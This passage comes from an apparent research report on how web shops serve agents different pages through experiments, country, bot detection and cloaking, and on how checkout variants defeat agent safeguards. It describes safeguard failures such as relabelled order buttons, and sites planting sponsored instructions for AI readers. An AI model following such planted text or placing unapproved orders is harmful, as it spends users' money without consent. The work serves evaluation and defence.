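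Expedia sorted visitors into three buckets by cookie as part of an ordinary experiment, and the company confirmed that it tested extensively. This sorting explained why two identical test browsers never received the same hotels, while browsers with different settings sometimes matched perfectly. A browser that cleared its cookies after every search landed in the first bucket 62% of the time, in the second 21% and in the third 9%. The remaining results matched no known bucket. Outsiders could therefore estimate the share of visitors in each bucket without seeing the site's code. Two of the buckets placed more expensive hotels near the top of the page, so an agent that books the first suitable room would spend more in those buckets, even though each hotel cost the same in all three.

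In a later audit, *Who is fiddling with prices?*, Iordanou, Soriente and colleagues (2017) reached a similar conclusion about prices. They built a system that let people check a price through other users' browsers, and ran it for several months with about 1,000 users. They found that prices differed between countries, and that several retailers also charged people in the same country different prices for the same product. They attributed the differences within countries to A/B tests, not personal data.

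News sites showed little personalization. In *Web Privacy Measurement*, Englehardt, Eubank and colleagues (2014) trained 432 browser profiles on nine of them. Most of the profiles visited articles on a single subject, such as sports, for two weeks. The front pages then showed these profiles the same mix of subjects as they showed profiles with no history. On article pages, the share of recommended links on a profile's favorite subject rose or fell by 3.1% to 19.2%. Englehardt and colleagues concluded that the press had greatly overstated the effect of reading history.

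These audits are a weak guide to checkouts in 2026. They are nine to twelve years old, and companies can now collect and analyze far more data about each customer. Hannak and colleagues looked only at search results, and they warned that their method could detect personalization but not prove its absence. None of the three audits tested whether two customers with the same basket go through the same steps to pay.

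Newer evidence consists mostly of statements about what companies could do and denials that they do it. The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), published in August, says the extent of the practice "is not well understood". In October the agency ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Walmart, Target, Uber and Delta Air Lines, to explain how they set prices. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) reports that each company has 45 days from receiving its order to respond, and that the FTC has given no date for publishing its findings. Delta, JetBlue, Instacart and Walmart deny using personal data to set individual prices, according to *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data* (Durbin, 2026). Until the FTC publishes its findings, an evaluator can reasonably start by assuming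 that an unexplained price difference comes from a randomized experiment, and look for personal targeting if that doesn't explain it.

Targeting is more likely in discounts than in list prices. Instacart's tools let retailers and brands aim offers at new or existing customers, people who live near a competing store, or people with certain habits in physical shops. The company told Groundwork Collaborative that brands advertising on its platform may use behavioral data to decide who gets a discount, and it told Consumer Reports that tests of promotions would continue after the price tests ended. New accounts are an obvious target for such offers. If a site gives new customers $20 off, an evaluator using a new account pays $103.93 for the $123.93 basket. That is below the $120 cap, so the test again includes no purchase that the cap should block.

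## How a visitor's country changes the page and the legal effect of a click

A site can also work out a customer's country from the delivery address in their account. The country affects the language, currency and payment methods on the page. It also affects what happens after a mistaken click, because some countries give people a legal right to undo an online purchase, while others leave refunds mostly to the shop.

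### How a site infers the country

To work out a visitor's country, most sites start with the network address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Commercial databases list the country where each block of these numbers is in use. The browser also sends a language preference, such as "fr-FR" for French as spoken in France. A company with a separate domain for each country may assume that anyone who opens its .fr site wants the French version. A delivery address is usually the most accurate clue, but the site doesn't have it until the customer logs in or reaches the checkout.

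These clues point to the same country for most people who shop from home, but they often conflict for an agent that runs on a company's servers. Suppose an agent in a Virginia data center shops for a user in Lyon. Its network address points to the United States, and its browser probably requests English unless the developer has changed the setting. If the agent opens the shop's .com address, it will probably get the American page, with prices in dollars. Once it logs in, the site has the user's Lyon address. The site might then switch to euros, redirect the agent to the .fr shop with an empty cart, or keep the American page and treat the order as a foreign delivery. The user might never see the American page when opening the same .com address at home.

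A spending cap that compares only numbers can fail when the currency changes. If an American user sets a cap of $120 and the agent, running in Frankfurt, is shown a total of €115, the order goes through because 115 is less than 120. At $1.10 to the euro, the order costs $126.50.

*The Impact of User Location on Cookie Notices* (van Eijk, Asghari and colleagues, 2021) examined whether a visitor's location affects which sites show cookie notices, the messages that ask visitors to accept tracking. In January 2019, the team loaded about 1,500 websites from each of 18 countries using a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a server elsewhere. The site's domain mattered far more than the visitor's location. Notices appeared on 67% of .fr sites and 21% of .pt sites, and the visitor's location barely changed those figures. The exception was .com sites, where visiting from inside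 the EU roughly doubled the odds of a notice, partly because sites such as google.com redirected visitors to a local version.

The crawler set its browser language to match each location, so the study can't separate the effect of language from that of the network address. The study is also nearly eight years old and did not examine checkouts. Still, it suggests that an evaluator should try a shop's national domains first if it has them. If a shop serves everyone from one .com domain, the network address and the language setting are more likely to matter.

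### The same sites from five countries

In *Where You Are Changes What You Get*, Chouaki, Agarwal and Siby (2026) made a much larger comparison. Between March and May 2026, they visited the same 10,000 globally popular websites from machines in Algeria, Germany, India, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United States. On each site they tried to load up to three pages and accept any cookie banner. They loaded every page three times, each time with a new browser profile, and counted a difference between countries only if it held on all three visits.

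This rule removes most page churn and hidden experiments, but not all. If a site splits visitors evenly between two designs by cookie, there is a 1 in 32 chance that all three visits from one country get one design and all three from another country get the other (2 × ½³ × ½³). The site would then seem to vary by country when it doesn't.

The differences between countries were still large. Chouaki and colleagues found that, for any two countries, only 38–50% of sites loaded exactly the same trackers (outside services that follow visitors from site to site), and 15–18% loaded entirely different ones. About 7.5% of sites sent different versions of the security policy that controls which outside code may run on a page. The *Guardian*'s website embedded 278 frames from other companies when visited from the UAE and none when visited from Germany.

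An evaluator could also easily mistake changes between visits for an effect of country. On 15–23% of sites, the set of outside scripts changed between visits from the same country. A simple comparison across countries found differences on about 40% of sites. After the researchers excluded the sites that varied within a country, 20–26% still differed by country.

In a few cases they found the line of code that caused the difference. A script on the German finance site finanzen.net loads one tracker only if the visitor's country is Germany or Austria, and uses a different server for each. A script from the Russian company Yandex runs one method of identifying browsers only if a setting called "isEU" equals zero. An evaluator who finds a check like this can see which countries to test, much as Reisman could identify experiments by reading Optimizely's scripts.

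Trackers and security policies rarely change what an agent clicks, and the crawler never logged in or filled a cart. The finding most relevant to purchases is that the script for Tabby, a pay-later service, appeared on 12 storefronts for the UAE, including michaelkors.ae, and nowhere else in the study. An agent that accepts the first payment method offered on such a site could commit its user to a debt. But those storefronts have their own domains, so they aren't variants of a single address. The study provides strong evidence that sites adapt their code to the visitor's country, but only weak evidence about how often they adapt the order step.

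A VPN lets evaluators test from many countries without placing a machine in each one, but it can change how sites behave. Chouaki and colleagues compared the two methods on 1,500 of their sites, using VPN connections from Germany. Of the 1,157 sites they could reach from all five countries, 713 behaved differently over the VPN than on a local machine in at least one country. The difference was small for the United States, where the median site made 214 network requests on a local machine and 217 over the VPN. For India the figures were 120 and 375, perhaps because the VPN bypassed local filtering. A VPN may therefore be an acceptable substitute for a local machine only in some countries, and some sites refuse VPN connections.

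### Consent banners

A consent banner is often the first thing a European visitor has to click. Rasaii, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cookieverse*, crawled 10,000 popular websites in early 2022 from Amazon's data centers in eight locations. They found banners on about 47% of the sites when visiting from Germany and Sweden, and on fewer than 30% when visiting from the other six locations, which included Mumbai, São Paulo and two in the United States. Location made a larger difference here than in van Eijk and colleagues' study, probably because a worldwide list of popular sites contains more .com addresses.

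Cookie banners can interfere with safeguards that check the wording of buttons. A rule that pauses the agent before it clicks any button labeled "Accept" or "Agree" would keep it from accepting a contract without the user's approval. But the rule would also interrupt European users on many of the sites they visit, and they may start approving requests without reading them. If the developer exempts "Accept" to avoid this, the agent can accept a shop's terms of sale without asking.

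Researchers who built tools to click on banners found that buttons are hard to recognize by their text. A tool by Rasaii and colleagues looked for words such as "accept" and got 430 of 444 buttons right in a manual check. On 13 of the others it clicked the wrong button because the label negated an acceptance word, as in "NOT Accept". Jha, Trevisan and colleagues (2022), in *The Internet with Privacy Policies*, visited 500 popular sites in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom and found 186 different accept-button labels for essentially the same action. Order buttons may vary less, since European law restricts their wording, but a list of three English phrases would still cover few of the labels used across Europe.

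### The wording of the order button

The European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU* (2011) requires online shops to show the main features of the goods and the total price directly before the customer orders. If the customer orders by clicking a button, the button's label may contain only the words "order with obligation to pay" or an equally unambiguous phrase. If the shop breaks this rule, the order does not bind the customer.

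The rule limits which variants a law-abiding shop can serve. One of the invented experiments described earlier relabeled the grocery site's "Place order" button as "Continue". In the EU, that label would leave the shop unable to hold customers to their orders, so the shop has a good reason to exclude European visitors from the experiment. If a safeguard fails and an agent clicks such a button for a European user, the law reduces the damage, but the user's card is still charged, and the user has to notice and dispute the charge.

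The directive helps spending caps more directly, because the total must include taxes and delivery charges wherever the shop can calculate them in advance, and customers don't owe additional charges that the shop failed to disclose. The grocery checkout that displayed $112 and added a delivery fee afterwards would break this rule. A cap that relies on the displayed total should be more reliable on a European page that follows the law than on an American one. Shops must also disclose when they have personalized a price by automated decision-making, so an evaluator in the EU may learn from the disclosure what outsiders elsewhere have to infer from hundreds of screenshots.

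The directive doesn't fix the exact text, so each shop can choose its own unambiguous phrase in its customers' language. In Germany the standard label is "zahlungspflichtig bestellen", according to GetReadyStack's *Zahlungspflichtig bestellen button*, a page for a tool that checks shops' code for the buttons German law requires.

### The right to withdraw from a purchase

The directive also gives EU customers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases without giving a reason. The period starts when the customer receives the goods or, for services, when they agree to the contract. The shop must refund the price and the cost of standard delivery within 14 days of learning of the withdrawal, though it can wait until it receives the goods or proof that the customer has sent them. The customer usually pays the return postage. If the shop never told the customer about the right to withdraw,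 the customer gets another 12 months to use it.

The exceptions include many of the things people ask agents to buy. Customers have no right to withdraw from a hotel booking, a car rental or a concert ticket for a particular date. Personalized goods and food that spoils quickly are also exempt, so the grocery agent's user might be able to return the coffee beans but not the milk. The rule on order buttons covers plane and train tickets, but they carry no right of withdrawal. For a download, the right ends when the download begins, if the customer has agreed to this and the shop has confirmed it. Ticking a box with a label like "start my download now" can therefore make a reversible purchase final, and an agent could easily tick it as a routine step.

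If customers have no right to withdraw, a shop must tell them so before they order. A checking model that reads the whole page could use this notice to raise the risk level of the click. A model given only the description "book room for May 12" would need information about the law to do the same.

Since June 19, 2026, online shops have also had to provide a withdrawal function on their sites. The amending directive, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires a prominent link or button labelled "withdraw from contract here" or an equivalent. The customer enters or confirms a name, the contract and a way to receive the confirmation, then clicks a second button, "confirm withdrawal". The directive requires two steps to prevent accidental withdrawals, although the law firm Crowell & Moring's *From Checkout To Opt-Out* describes a single click. The duty also covers sellers outside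 the EU who target customers in it.

An evaluator can't assume that every European site has the new withdrawal button. EU countries have to write a directive into their own laws, and they don't all do so on time. The Dutch consumer regulator, ACM, confirmed that the duty to provide the button would apply in the Netherlands from June 19. Belgium had still not passed its law in May, according to Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops* (2026). Even where the law applies, a shop may not have the button. A check after the deadline found none in almost one in three German shops, according to Halm's *Widerrufsbutton?* (2026).

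The withdrawal function lets an agent undo a mistaken purchase, but the agent can also use it by mistake. Suppose a user asks the agent to change the delivery date of a sofa bought in a sale. If the agent withdraws from the purchase to buy the sofa again, the sale price may no longer be available. Safeguards should treat "confirm withdrawal" as a consequential click, but rules written before June 2026 probably don't list it.

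### Canceling a subscription

Withdrawal undoes a recent contract, whereas cancellation ends a subscription from some later date and usually brings no refund. German sites need a separate button for each. The cancellation button is labelled "Verträge hier kündigen" and the withdrawal button "Vertrag widerrufen", but an agent could translate both as "cancel contract". If a user signed up for a year's subscription by mistake ten days ago, the withdrawal button would normally bring a refund, while the cancellation button might only prevent a second year.

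In the United States, the FTC adopted a national "click to cancel" rule in 2024 to make cancellation easy, but a federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025, before most of its requirements took effect. According to the law firm Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*, the decision brought back the original 1973 rule. That rule covers only plans like the old book clubs, in which a seller announces each shipment and sends it unless the customer refuses.

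The FTC restarted its rulemaking on March 11, 2026, with a request for comments that ran until April 13. The agency could then propose a new rule or take no further action, according to the law firm Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026). In the meantime, the FTC has relied mainly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, according to the law firm Cooley's *FTC Issues New Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Negative Option Marketing* (2026). This 2010 law requires a "simple" way to stop recurring charges but does not prescribe a button or a number of clicks. Some states, including California, have more detailed rules, so a site may have reason to show different cancellation pages in different states.

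The United Kingdom kept the EU's rule on order buttons and its 14-day right of withdrawal when it left the bloc, but the EU added the withdrawal function later. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has separate rules for subscriptions, which require companies to send reminders before renewals, give customers additional cooling-off periods and make it easy to leave. The government scheduled these rules to start later than the Act's other consumer protections, so an evaluator should check which rules applied on the day of a test.

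These laws affect how many steps a cancellation takes and which page marks its end. An agent that has learned the German process could therefore stop too early on an American site, just as it could on an Amazon account with the longer process.

### One purchase in two countries

Suppose a shop sells a coffee machine from one .com address, for $199 in the United States and €199 in Germany. An agent buys one for a user in Ohio and another for a user in Hamburg, each time running on a server in the user's country. The developer has added a rule in ordinary code that pauses the agent and asks the user before it clicks any button containing "Place order", "Buy now" or "Pay".

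The rule pauses the agent in Ohio, where the last button is "Place order", but in Hamburg the button is "Zahlungspflichtig bestellen", which contains none of the three phrases, so the agent orders without asking. A quick test in Germany could miss the problem if the evaluator chose PayPal as the payment method. The "Pay" in the PayPal button would trigger the rule a page early, before the final total appeared, and the evaluator might record a success.

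Suppose the agent picks the wrong machine in 10% of sessions. Users in Ohio catch four out of five of these errors at the pause, so 2% of sessions there end in a wrong order. In Hamburg, all of these errors end in a wrong order, which is 10% of sessions. Measured by failure rate, the safeguard performs five times worse in Germany.

The average financial loss, however, is higher in Ohio than in Germany. The machine is on clearance, and in Ohio the shop sells it as a "final sale" with no refunds. No general federal law gives American customers a right to return goods they bought online, so each mistake costs $199, or an average of $3.98 per session (0.02 × 199). The Hamburg user withdraws from the purchase within 14 days of delivery and pays €12 to send the machine back, an average of €1.20 per session (0.10 × 12). An evaluator would fix the German rule first to reduce the number of failures,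 but would start with Ohio to reduce the money lost.

The German figure depends on users noticing the purchase before the withdrawal deadline. If half of them miss it, the average loss rises to €10.55 per session. If the agent had ordered the machine engraved with the user's name, the right to withdraw would not apply, and the loss would be €19.90. Many American shops also go beyond what the law requires and accept returns for longer than 14 days. An evaluator therefore has to check the terms of the particular purchase before deciding whether a click is irreversible.

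Adding the German phrase to the rule would make it work for this shop, but another shop might use "jetzt kaufen" ("buy now"). A checking model would probably recognize both phrases, since current models read German well. If the shop runs the same software in both countries, the developer could also have the rule look for the request that submits the order, which might be the same in both languages.

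The result changes again if the Hamburg user's agent runs in Virginia. The site treats it as an American visitor and serves the English page, so the rule finds "Place order" and pauses the agent. If the shop targets German customers, the user still has the right to withdraw, because the right belongs to the customer wherever the agent runs. The page might lack the withdrawal function, but the user can still withdraw by sending an email that clearly states the decision. The developer's tests in Virginia would all pass, but the rule would stop working if the company moved its European users' agents to Frankfurt to make them faster, even if nobody had changed the agent, the rule or the shop.

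## How sites treat visitors they recognize as automated

Moving an agent to another server can change its apparent country and also make it look automated, because an address in a data center suggests that the visitor is a program. Many sites treat programs differently from people. They may refuse the request, ask for proof that the visitor is human, leave the visitor out of experiments or send a page written for machines. Sites usually do this to stop abuse, such as break-ins with stolen passwords, but these defenses also affect agents working for ordinary customers.

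### How a site recognizes an agent

The simplest signal is the name a visitor declares. Every request from a browser includes a line of text called the User-Agent, which normally gives the browser's name and version and the operating system. Some AI companies put a product name there instead. OpenAI's software for fetching a page at a user's request uses "ChatGPT-User", and Anthropic's uses "Claude-User".

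A site can check the name a visitor declares against its network address. AI companies publish the addresses their fetchers use, so a request that declares "ChatGPT-User" from any other address may come from an impostor. A data center address suggests an automated visitor even when the request declares no special name, since few people browse from data centers.

Scripts on the page can also read other browser characteristics, such as screen size, fonts and a property that is "true" when software controls the browser. *Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026) reports visits to 10,000 popular sites, of which 7,944 could be analyzed. Of those, 34% read this property, though a site that reads it may not act on it.

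The last signal is behavior. For *FP-Agent* (2026), Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria built a website for booking flights, shopping and posting in a forum, then recorded how seven agents and 56 students used it. The agents' pointers jumped straight to each button, while the students' pointers moved there continuously. A classifier trained on typing, scrolling and mouse behavior scored above 0.99 out of 1 at telling the agents apart from people and from each other, compared with 0.82 for a classifier that used only browser characteristics. When a task was missing from the training data, the behavioral classifier's score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) also uses the timing of an agent's network traffic.

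A site may recognize an agent only late in a session. When Wang and colleagues combined browser characteristics with behavior, their classifier's accuracy leveled off after about a minute. They point out that a site could then switch the visitor to a different version. An agent might browse ordinary product pages and then reach an unusual checkout, so a test that starts at the checkout could get a different page from one that starts at the home page. They did not see any shop do this, and the defenses they tried were much cruder than their classifier. Free AI-bot blocking tools from Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects other companies' websites, fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, probably because it identifies itself.

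### The test setup as a source of variation

These signals make the evaluator's own equipment part of the visitor profile. Evaluators often run agents on rented servers in "headless" browsers, which have no visible window, so that they can run many agents at once. A customer may run the same agent as an extension in an ordinary browser at home. The same shop can show these two agents different pages, even when the model and safeguard are identical.

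Gundelach and colleagues measured how the browser alone affects blocking. They visited each site from a data center in Nuremberg using Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, and Firefox, each with a visible window and without one (headless). Sites blocked headless Chromium on 15% of visits and the other three setups on about 7%. Among the 6,936 sites that responded to both versions of Chromium, 772 blocked only the headless one and 14 blocked only the one with a window. All four setups used the same IP address for a given site, so the address can't explain the difference.

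Blocks can be hard to identify. About 26% of the sites delivered by Akamai, one of Cloudflare's competitors, blocked at least one setup, but nearly all of those that did returned a generic error page that looked like a server fault. Gundelach and colleagues reviewed 81 papers that relied on automated browsers and found that 83% did not discuss blocking.

Blocked runs can make a safeguard look better than it is, because an agent that never reaches a shop can't place an unauthorized order there. Suppose 40 of 200 test runs end at a block page, and the agent orders without asking in 16 of the other 160. The failure rate is 10% among the runs that reached a shop, but 8% if the evaluator divides by all 200. For customers whose agents get through, 10% is the better estimate, though it assumes that the shops that blocked the test resemble those that didn't.

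### How PARALLAX separates special treatment from page churn

An altered page is harder to notice than a block. If an evaluator opened a page once as an agent and once as an ordinary browser, the text would often differ just because headlines and advertisements rotate. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) presents PARALLAX, a system built to distinguish these routine changes from cloaking, the practice of deliberately showing automated visitors different content from what people see.

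PARALLAX fetches each page under 16 declared identities while keeping the connection and the client software the same. It starts with a reference fetch declared as Chrome, goes through the other 15 identities in random order, and ends with a second reference fetch. It also inserts a third Chrome fetch at a random point. The 18 requests take one to two minutes, so the site has little time to change.

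The system then calculates the displacement, a measure of how much the main text changed beyond the page's own variation:

Δ = min[δ(r₁, p), δ(r₂, p)] − δ(r₁, r₂)

Here p is the page served to the declared identity, and r₁ and r₂ are the first and last reference pages. The function δ measures the distance between two texts. It splits each text into overlapping sequences of five words, divides the number of distinct sequences they share by the number of distinct sequences across the two texts, and subtracts the result from 1. Identical texts score 0, and texts with no sequence in common score 1. The displacement is the distance from p to the more similar reference page, minus the distance between the two reference pages.

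Suppose rotating headlines make the two reference pages differ by 0.04, and the page served to ChatGPT-User differs from them by 0.30 and 0.28. The displacement is 0.28 − 0.04 = 0.24. This exceeds the main experiment's threshold of 0.05, so PARALLAX would flag the page as altered. If the agent's page had only the usual headline changes, its distances might be 0.05 and 0.04. The displacement would then be zero, and PARALLAX would not flag it.

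A second measure catches short additions to long pages. It counts the words in sentences that appear on the agent's page but on neither reference page, then subtracts the number that page churn typically adds. PARALLAX flags a page if either measure exceeds its threshold.

The third Chrome fetch shows how often these rules raise a false alarm. It has the same declared identity as the reference fetches, so any flag it triggers must come from churn. A page has more time to change before a late fetch than before an early one, so the third Chrome fetch is placed at random in the order, giving it the same chance of an early or late slot as the other identities. Chen and colleagues used half of the sites to set thresholds at which this fetch would trigger a flag on at most 1% of sites. On the other half, those thresholds produced a false alarm rate of 0.9%.

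Without this calibration, the experiment would have been nearly useless for detecting altered pages. A plain text comparison flagged 7.2% of sites for the extra Chrome fetch and 7.7–8.9% for the AI identities, so almost all the differences it flagged for the AI identities could have been churn.

### What sites served to declared agents

Chen and colleagues ran PARALLAX in October 2026 on the 10,000 most popular domains. Removing domains without a usable page and merging duplicates left 4,705 sites. On a university connection, a client that declared itself as ChatGPT-User received the same page as Chrome on 74% of these sites, an altered page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. The table compares these results with those for other identities.

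| Declared identity | Sites that refused it | Sites that altered the page |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, third fetch | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Googlebot (Google's search crawler) | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI's crawler for training data) | 26.2% | 4.3% |

Sites refused the unknown bot far less often than bots with well-known names, so most refusals depended on the particular name. But they refused Googlebot about as often as ChatGPT-User, which suggests that the refusals reflect a general policy on familiar bots more than hostility to AI. Sites altered pages much less often than they refused bots, and most of the alterations also affected the unknown bot.

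The rates were higher on sites where agents spend money. Shops refused AI companies' live-request fetchers 29% of the time, and travel sites refused them 37% of the time, though the sample included only 83 travel sites. Shops and travel sites also had the highest rates of altered pages, at 7.5% and 8.4%. When the researchers fetched the flagged pages again four to five days later, 98.6% of the refusals and 90% of the alterations recurred, so an evaluator who finds either can usually study it further.

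Refusals depended on the client software and the connection as well as the declared name. Of 1,028 sites that served a full Chrome browser on the university network, about 10% refused a simpler client that declared the same name, and 19% refused a full browser that declared the name ChatGPT-User. A home connection lowered the refusal rates by three to four percentage points.

An evaluator can't predict refusals from a site's published policy. Many sites have a robots.txt file that lists which bots may visit which pages, but 88% of the refusals of live fetchers came from sites whose file did not exclude the fetcher. Companies such as Cloudflare and Akamai refuse many requests before they reach the site. These two companies deliver 49% of the sites in the study and accounted for 75% of the refusals.

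Most of the refusals went to clients that could not prove their identity. The researchers took 180 pages that sites had refused to serve their own client when it declared itself as Claude-User, and requested them through Anthropic's product. The product's fetcher sends the same name from one of Anthropic's published addresses, and it received 77% of the pages. It declined to fetch another 14% because of robots.txt or a similar opt-out, and sites blocked only 2%. A test client that copies a product's name is therefore a poor substitute for the product. Anthropic can test from its own addresses, but an outside evaluator has to run the product itself. The 21% refusal rate for ChatGPT-User probably also overstates how often sites refuse OpenAI's real fetcher, although the researchers checked this only for Anthropic's.

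Altered pages changed the information users would receive. The researchers had six models summarize pages and answer questions about them, and another model judged whether the answers differed materially from answers based on the Chrome page. Answers based on two Chrome fetches of the same page differed materially up to 25% of the time. When a site had removed text from the agent's version, the rate was 61–78 percentage points higher than for two Chrome fetches.

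The study covers only public pages, which is its main limitation for safeguards. The researchers excluded login and cart pages and never reached a checkout. The main comparison also used a client that doesn't run scripts, so it would have missed experiments that change the page in the browser. All the measurements come from one week in October.

PARALLAX could also miss the kind of change that defeats a safeguard. Suppose a shop serves agents a 400-word page that differs from the ordinary one only in its order button, which reads "Continue" instead of "Place order". The new label changes about a dozen of the five-word sequences, so the displacement is about 0.03, below the threshold. It also adds only one word, and the second measure ignores additions of fewer than eight. PARALLAX would also miss a changed price or a button that exists only as an image. An evaluator could keep the paired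 fetches and the random third one, but should compare button labels, totals and the order of steps directly.

### Whether recognized bots take part in experiments

Most experiments are meant to measure human behavior, so bots distort the results. Makris (2024), in *Your go-to guide for Online Bot Filtering*, reports that bots made up between 0% and 50% of recorded exposures to experiments and new features at companies using Statsig's testing software. Vendors respond in two ways, which affect an evaluator very differently.

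More commonly, sites give a bot a variant as usual but leave it out of the results. Conductrics' *Bots and Crawlers* describes software that randomly assigns a recognized bot to design A or B, like any other visitor, but doesn't count the visit. Optimizely's *Filter bot and spider traffic from results*, which covers its website experiments, and Convert's *Exclude bots from your experiments* describe the same approach, though Convert's also explains how a site can add a rule to keep bots out.

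Vendors do this partly because of search engines. Google warns site owners that, even during an experiment, showing its crawler different pages from those people see counts as cloaking and can get a site removed from search results. That warning concerns Google's crawler, so a site could probably exclude AI agents from its experiments without risking its search ranking.

The other approach is to give recognized bots the default page. Croct's *Bot exclusion* describes a filter that does this for known bots unless the site disables it. Statsig's customers can choose which features and variants bots receive. VWO's *Preventing Bot Traffic from Impacting Your Experiments* recommends that sites filter out bots before the software chooses a variant. VWO's customers can also exclude data centers' IP address ranges from tracking.

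Suppose the grocery site uses a default-page filter and gives 10% of visitors the new checkout, where the agent orders without asking in 60% of sessions. An evaluator runs 500 sessions, each with fresh cookies. If the site doesn't recognize the test agent, about 50 sessions should get the new checkout, and about 30 of those should end in an unauthorized order. If the site does recognize it, all 500 sessions get the old checkout and the evaluator finds no problem. More runs would not help, because the filter acts before the random assignment.

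The second result is correct if the released agent also declares itself as a bot, because its users will get the old checkout too, at least until the site makes the new one the default. But vendors' filters rely mainly on the User-Agent, and many agents that run in a customer's own browser send that browser's User-Agent, so the site will include them in the experiment. An evaluator should therefore test with the identity and setup that the released agent uses. Even a well-meant label can change the result, because Conductrics, for example, treats any visitor whose User-Agent contains "bot", "monitor" or "synthetic" as a bot.

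Sites may also stop personalizing pages for visitors they recognize as automated. Adobe's *How Target works* says that the company's testing software may show a known bot any variant, but doesn't create or retrieve a visitor profile for it. A recognized agent might therefore miss an offer or page that the software would have chosen from the customer's history. If an evaluator has built up an account's history for a test, the page the agent sees might not reflect it.

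When a site leaves recognized agents out of the results, their mistaken orders don't count as successes for the new checkout, but the problem also doesn't appear in its experiment reports.

### Signed requests and pages made for agents

A declared name is easy to copy, and a list of approved addresses doesn't help small developers who have no address range of their own. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose a standard in which an agent signs its requests with a secret key and its developer publishes the matching public key, so sites can confirm who sent a request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* says the product's cloud browser already signs its requests this way so that sites can admit it. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduces a category of "signed agents" for agents that act for individual users.

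Signatures should reduce mistaken refusals, but they also let sites reliably show one company's agents a different page. An outside evaluator can't sign as another company's product, so an unsigned test copy may get a different page from the one the product gets. Signing is also voluntary. Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern as agents that did not sign at the time of their study.

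Some sites publish text specifically for AI systems. A site may offer a page in Markdown, a simple text format that is easier for a model to process than the page's full code. Of the 6,648 domains in the PARALLAX study that returned a web page, 17% had a file called llms.txt, which describes the site for language models. The owners of about 70 sites used this file to influence models, for example by naming products to recommend. In a test of 66 such instructions, models' answers matched the instruction 56.9% of the time when it was present and 50.0% when the researchers had removed it.

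Anyone can open an llms.txt file, but a page served only to agents is harder for a user to check. PARALLAX found four sites that addressed AI systems in text missing from the browser's copy. One of them, a major news publisher, included a bank's sponsored text in the page it served to AI identities but not in the versions for ordinary browsers and Googlebot. If a shop did the same with a product recommendation, an agent could buy the sponsored item, and a user who later opened the same address would not see why.

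## How variants change what agents do and whether safeguards hold

A different page does no harm if the agent behaves the same way on it and the safeguards still work. Each safeguard relies on particular features of the page. For example, a rule may need a button with certain words, and a spending cap may need an accurate total. If a site runs an experiment that changes only one of these features, it can disable one safeguard without affecting the others.

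### Five changes to one checkout

Suppose a grocery site's checkout has separate pages for delivery, payment and review. The review page lists the food and the total above a "Place order" button. Clicking the button opens a window that reads "Submit this order?", and the site charges the card only after a click on "Yes". The agent has all four kinds of safeguard. Its instructions require it to ask the user before ordering, a rule in ordinary code pauses it at any button whose label contains "Place order", a second model checks each click, and a cap limits spending to $120.

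The table shows what would probably happen if the site changed one feature at a time. The entries are predictions based on how the safeguards work.

| Change to the checkout | Agent asks the user | Rule on "Place order" | Checking model | $120 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Place order" becomes "Continue" | Probably works | Fails | Works if it sees the page | Works |
| One page replaces three | Works if the agent asks last | Works | Works if it checks the final click | May use an old total |
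| The site preselects an add-on | May not mention the add-on | Pauses, but doesn't find the add-on | Works if it sees the page | Blocks only totals over $120 |
| "Buy now" charges a saved card | Probably works | Fails | Works if it treats every "Buy now" as a purchase | May miss the delivery fee |
| The site drops the "Submit this order?" window | Fails if the agent waits for the window | Works | Works if it treats "Place order" as final | Works |

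Renaming the button defeats the rule because the code searches for text that is no longer there. The agent can still see a total, an address and a card number above the button, and a capable model will usually infer from them that "Continue" places the order. A checking model that reads the page can use the same details. If it receives only the description "click Continue", it depends on the agent to mention them, and an agent that recognized what the click would do would have asked the user anyway.

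Putting the whole checkout on one page keeps the "Place order" button but shows it before the agent has chosen a delivery time. If the agent asks the user to approve $114 and then picks a time with an $8 fee, it will place a $122 order that the user didn't approve. A cap on the actual charge would block that order, but software that read the total only once, when the page loaded, would let it through. A rule that watched for the address of the old review page would never act, because that page no longer exists.

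A preselected add-on is included in an order unless the customer removes it, such as a $4 "freshness guarantee" that raises a $110 order to $114. The agent asks whether to place the order for $114, and the user, who doesn't know the exact price of the groceries, agrees. The rule only makes the agent pause to ask the same uninformative question, and the $114 total doesn't trigger the cap. If the add-on is a free trial, the total doesn't change at all. A checking model that reads the page can catch the add-on by comparing the order with the user's list. The confirmation request can also work if it names every item and charge.

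With saved-card ordering, clicking "Buy now" on the product page places the order. The agent will probably ask before clicking because the label sounds like a purchase, but it may have learned from other sites that the button only opens a checkout. The rule fails because it covers only "Place order". The checking model also has trouble because, as described earlier, the same page can lead to a purchase for one customer and a payment form for another. A spending cap based on the page's contents would include the item's price but miss the delivery fee, which isn't shown there.

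The last change removes a step that the agent relied on, perhaps without the developer's knowledge. An agent that has often seen the "Submit this order?" window may click "Place order" just to open it, planning to ask the user at that point. Without the window, that click submits the order. The rule still works because it acts on the "Place order" button, but it would have failed if the developer had written it for the word "Yes".

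A spending cap that the payment card enforces is the only one of the four safeguards that works the same way in all five cases, because it doesn't depend on the page. It is also the weakest, since it would allow a $119 order that the user never approved.

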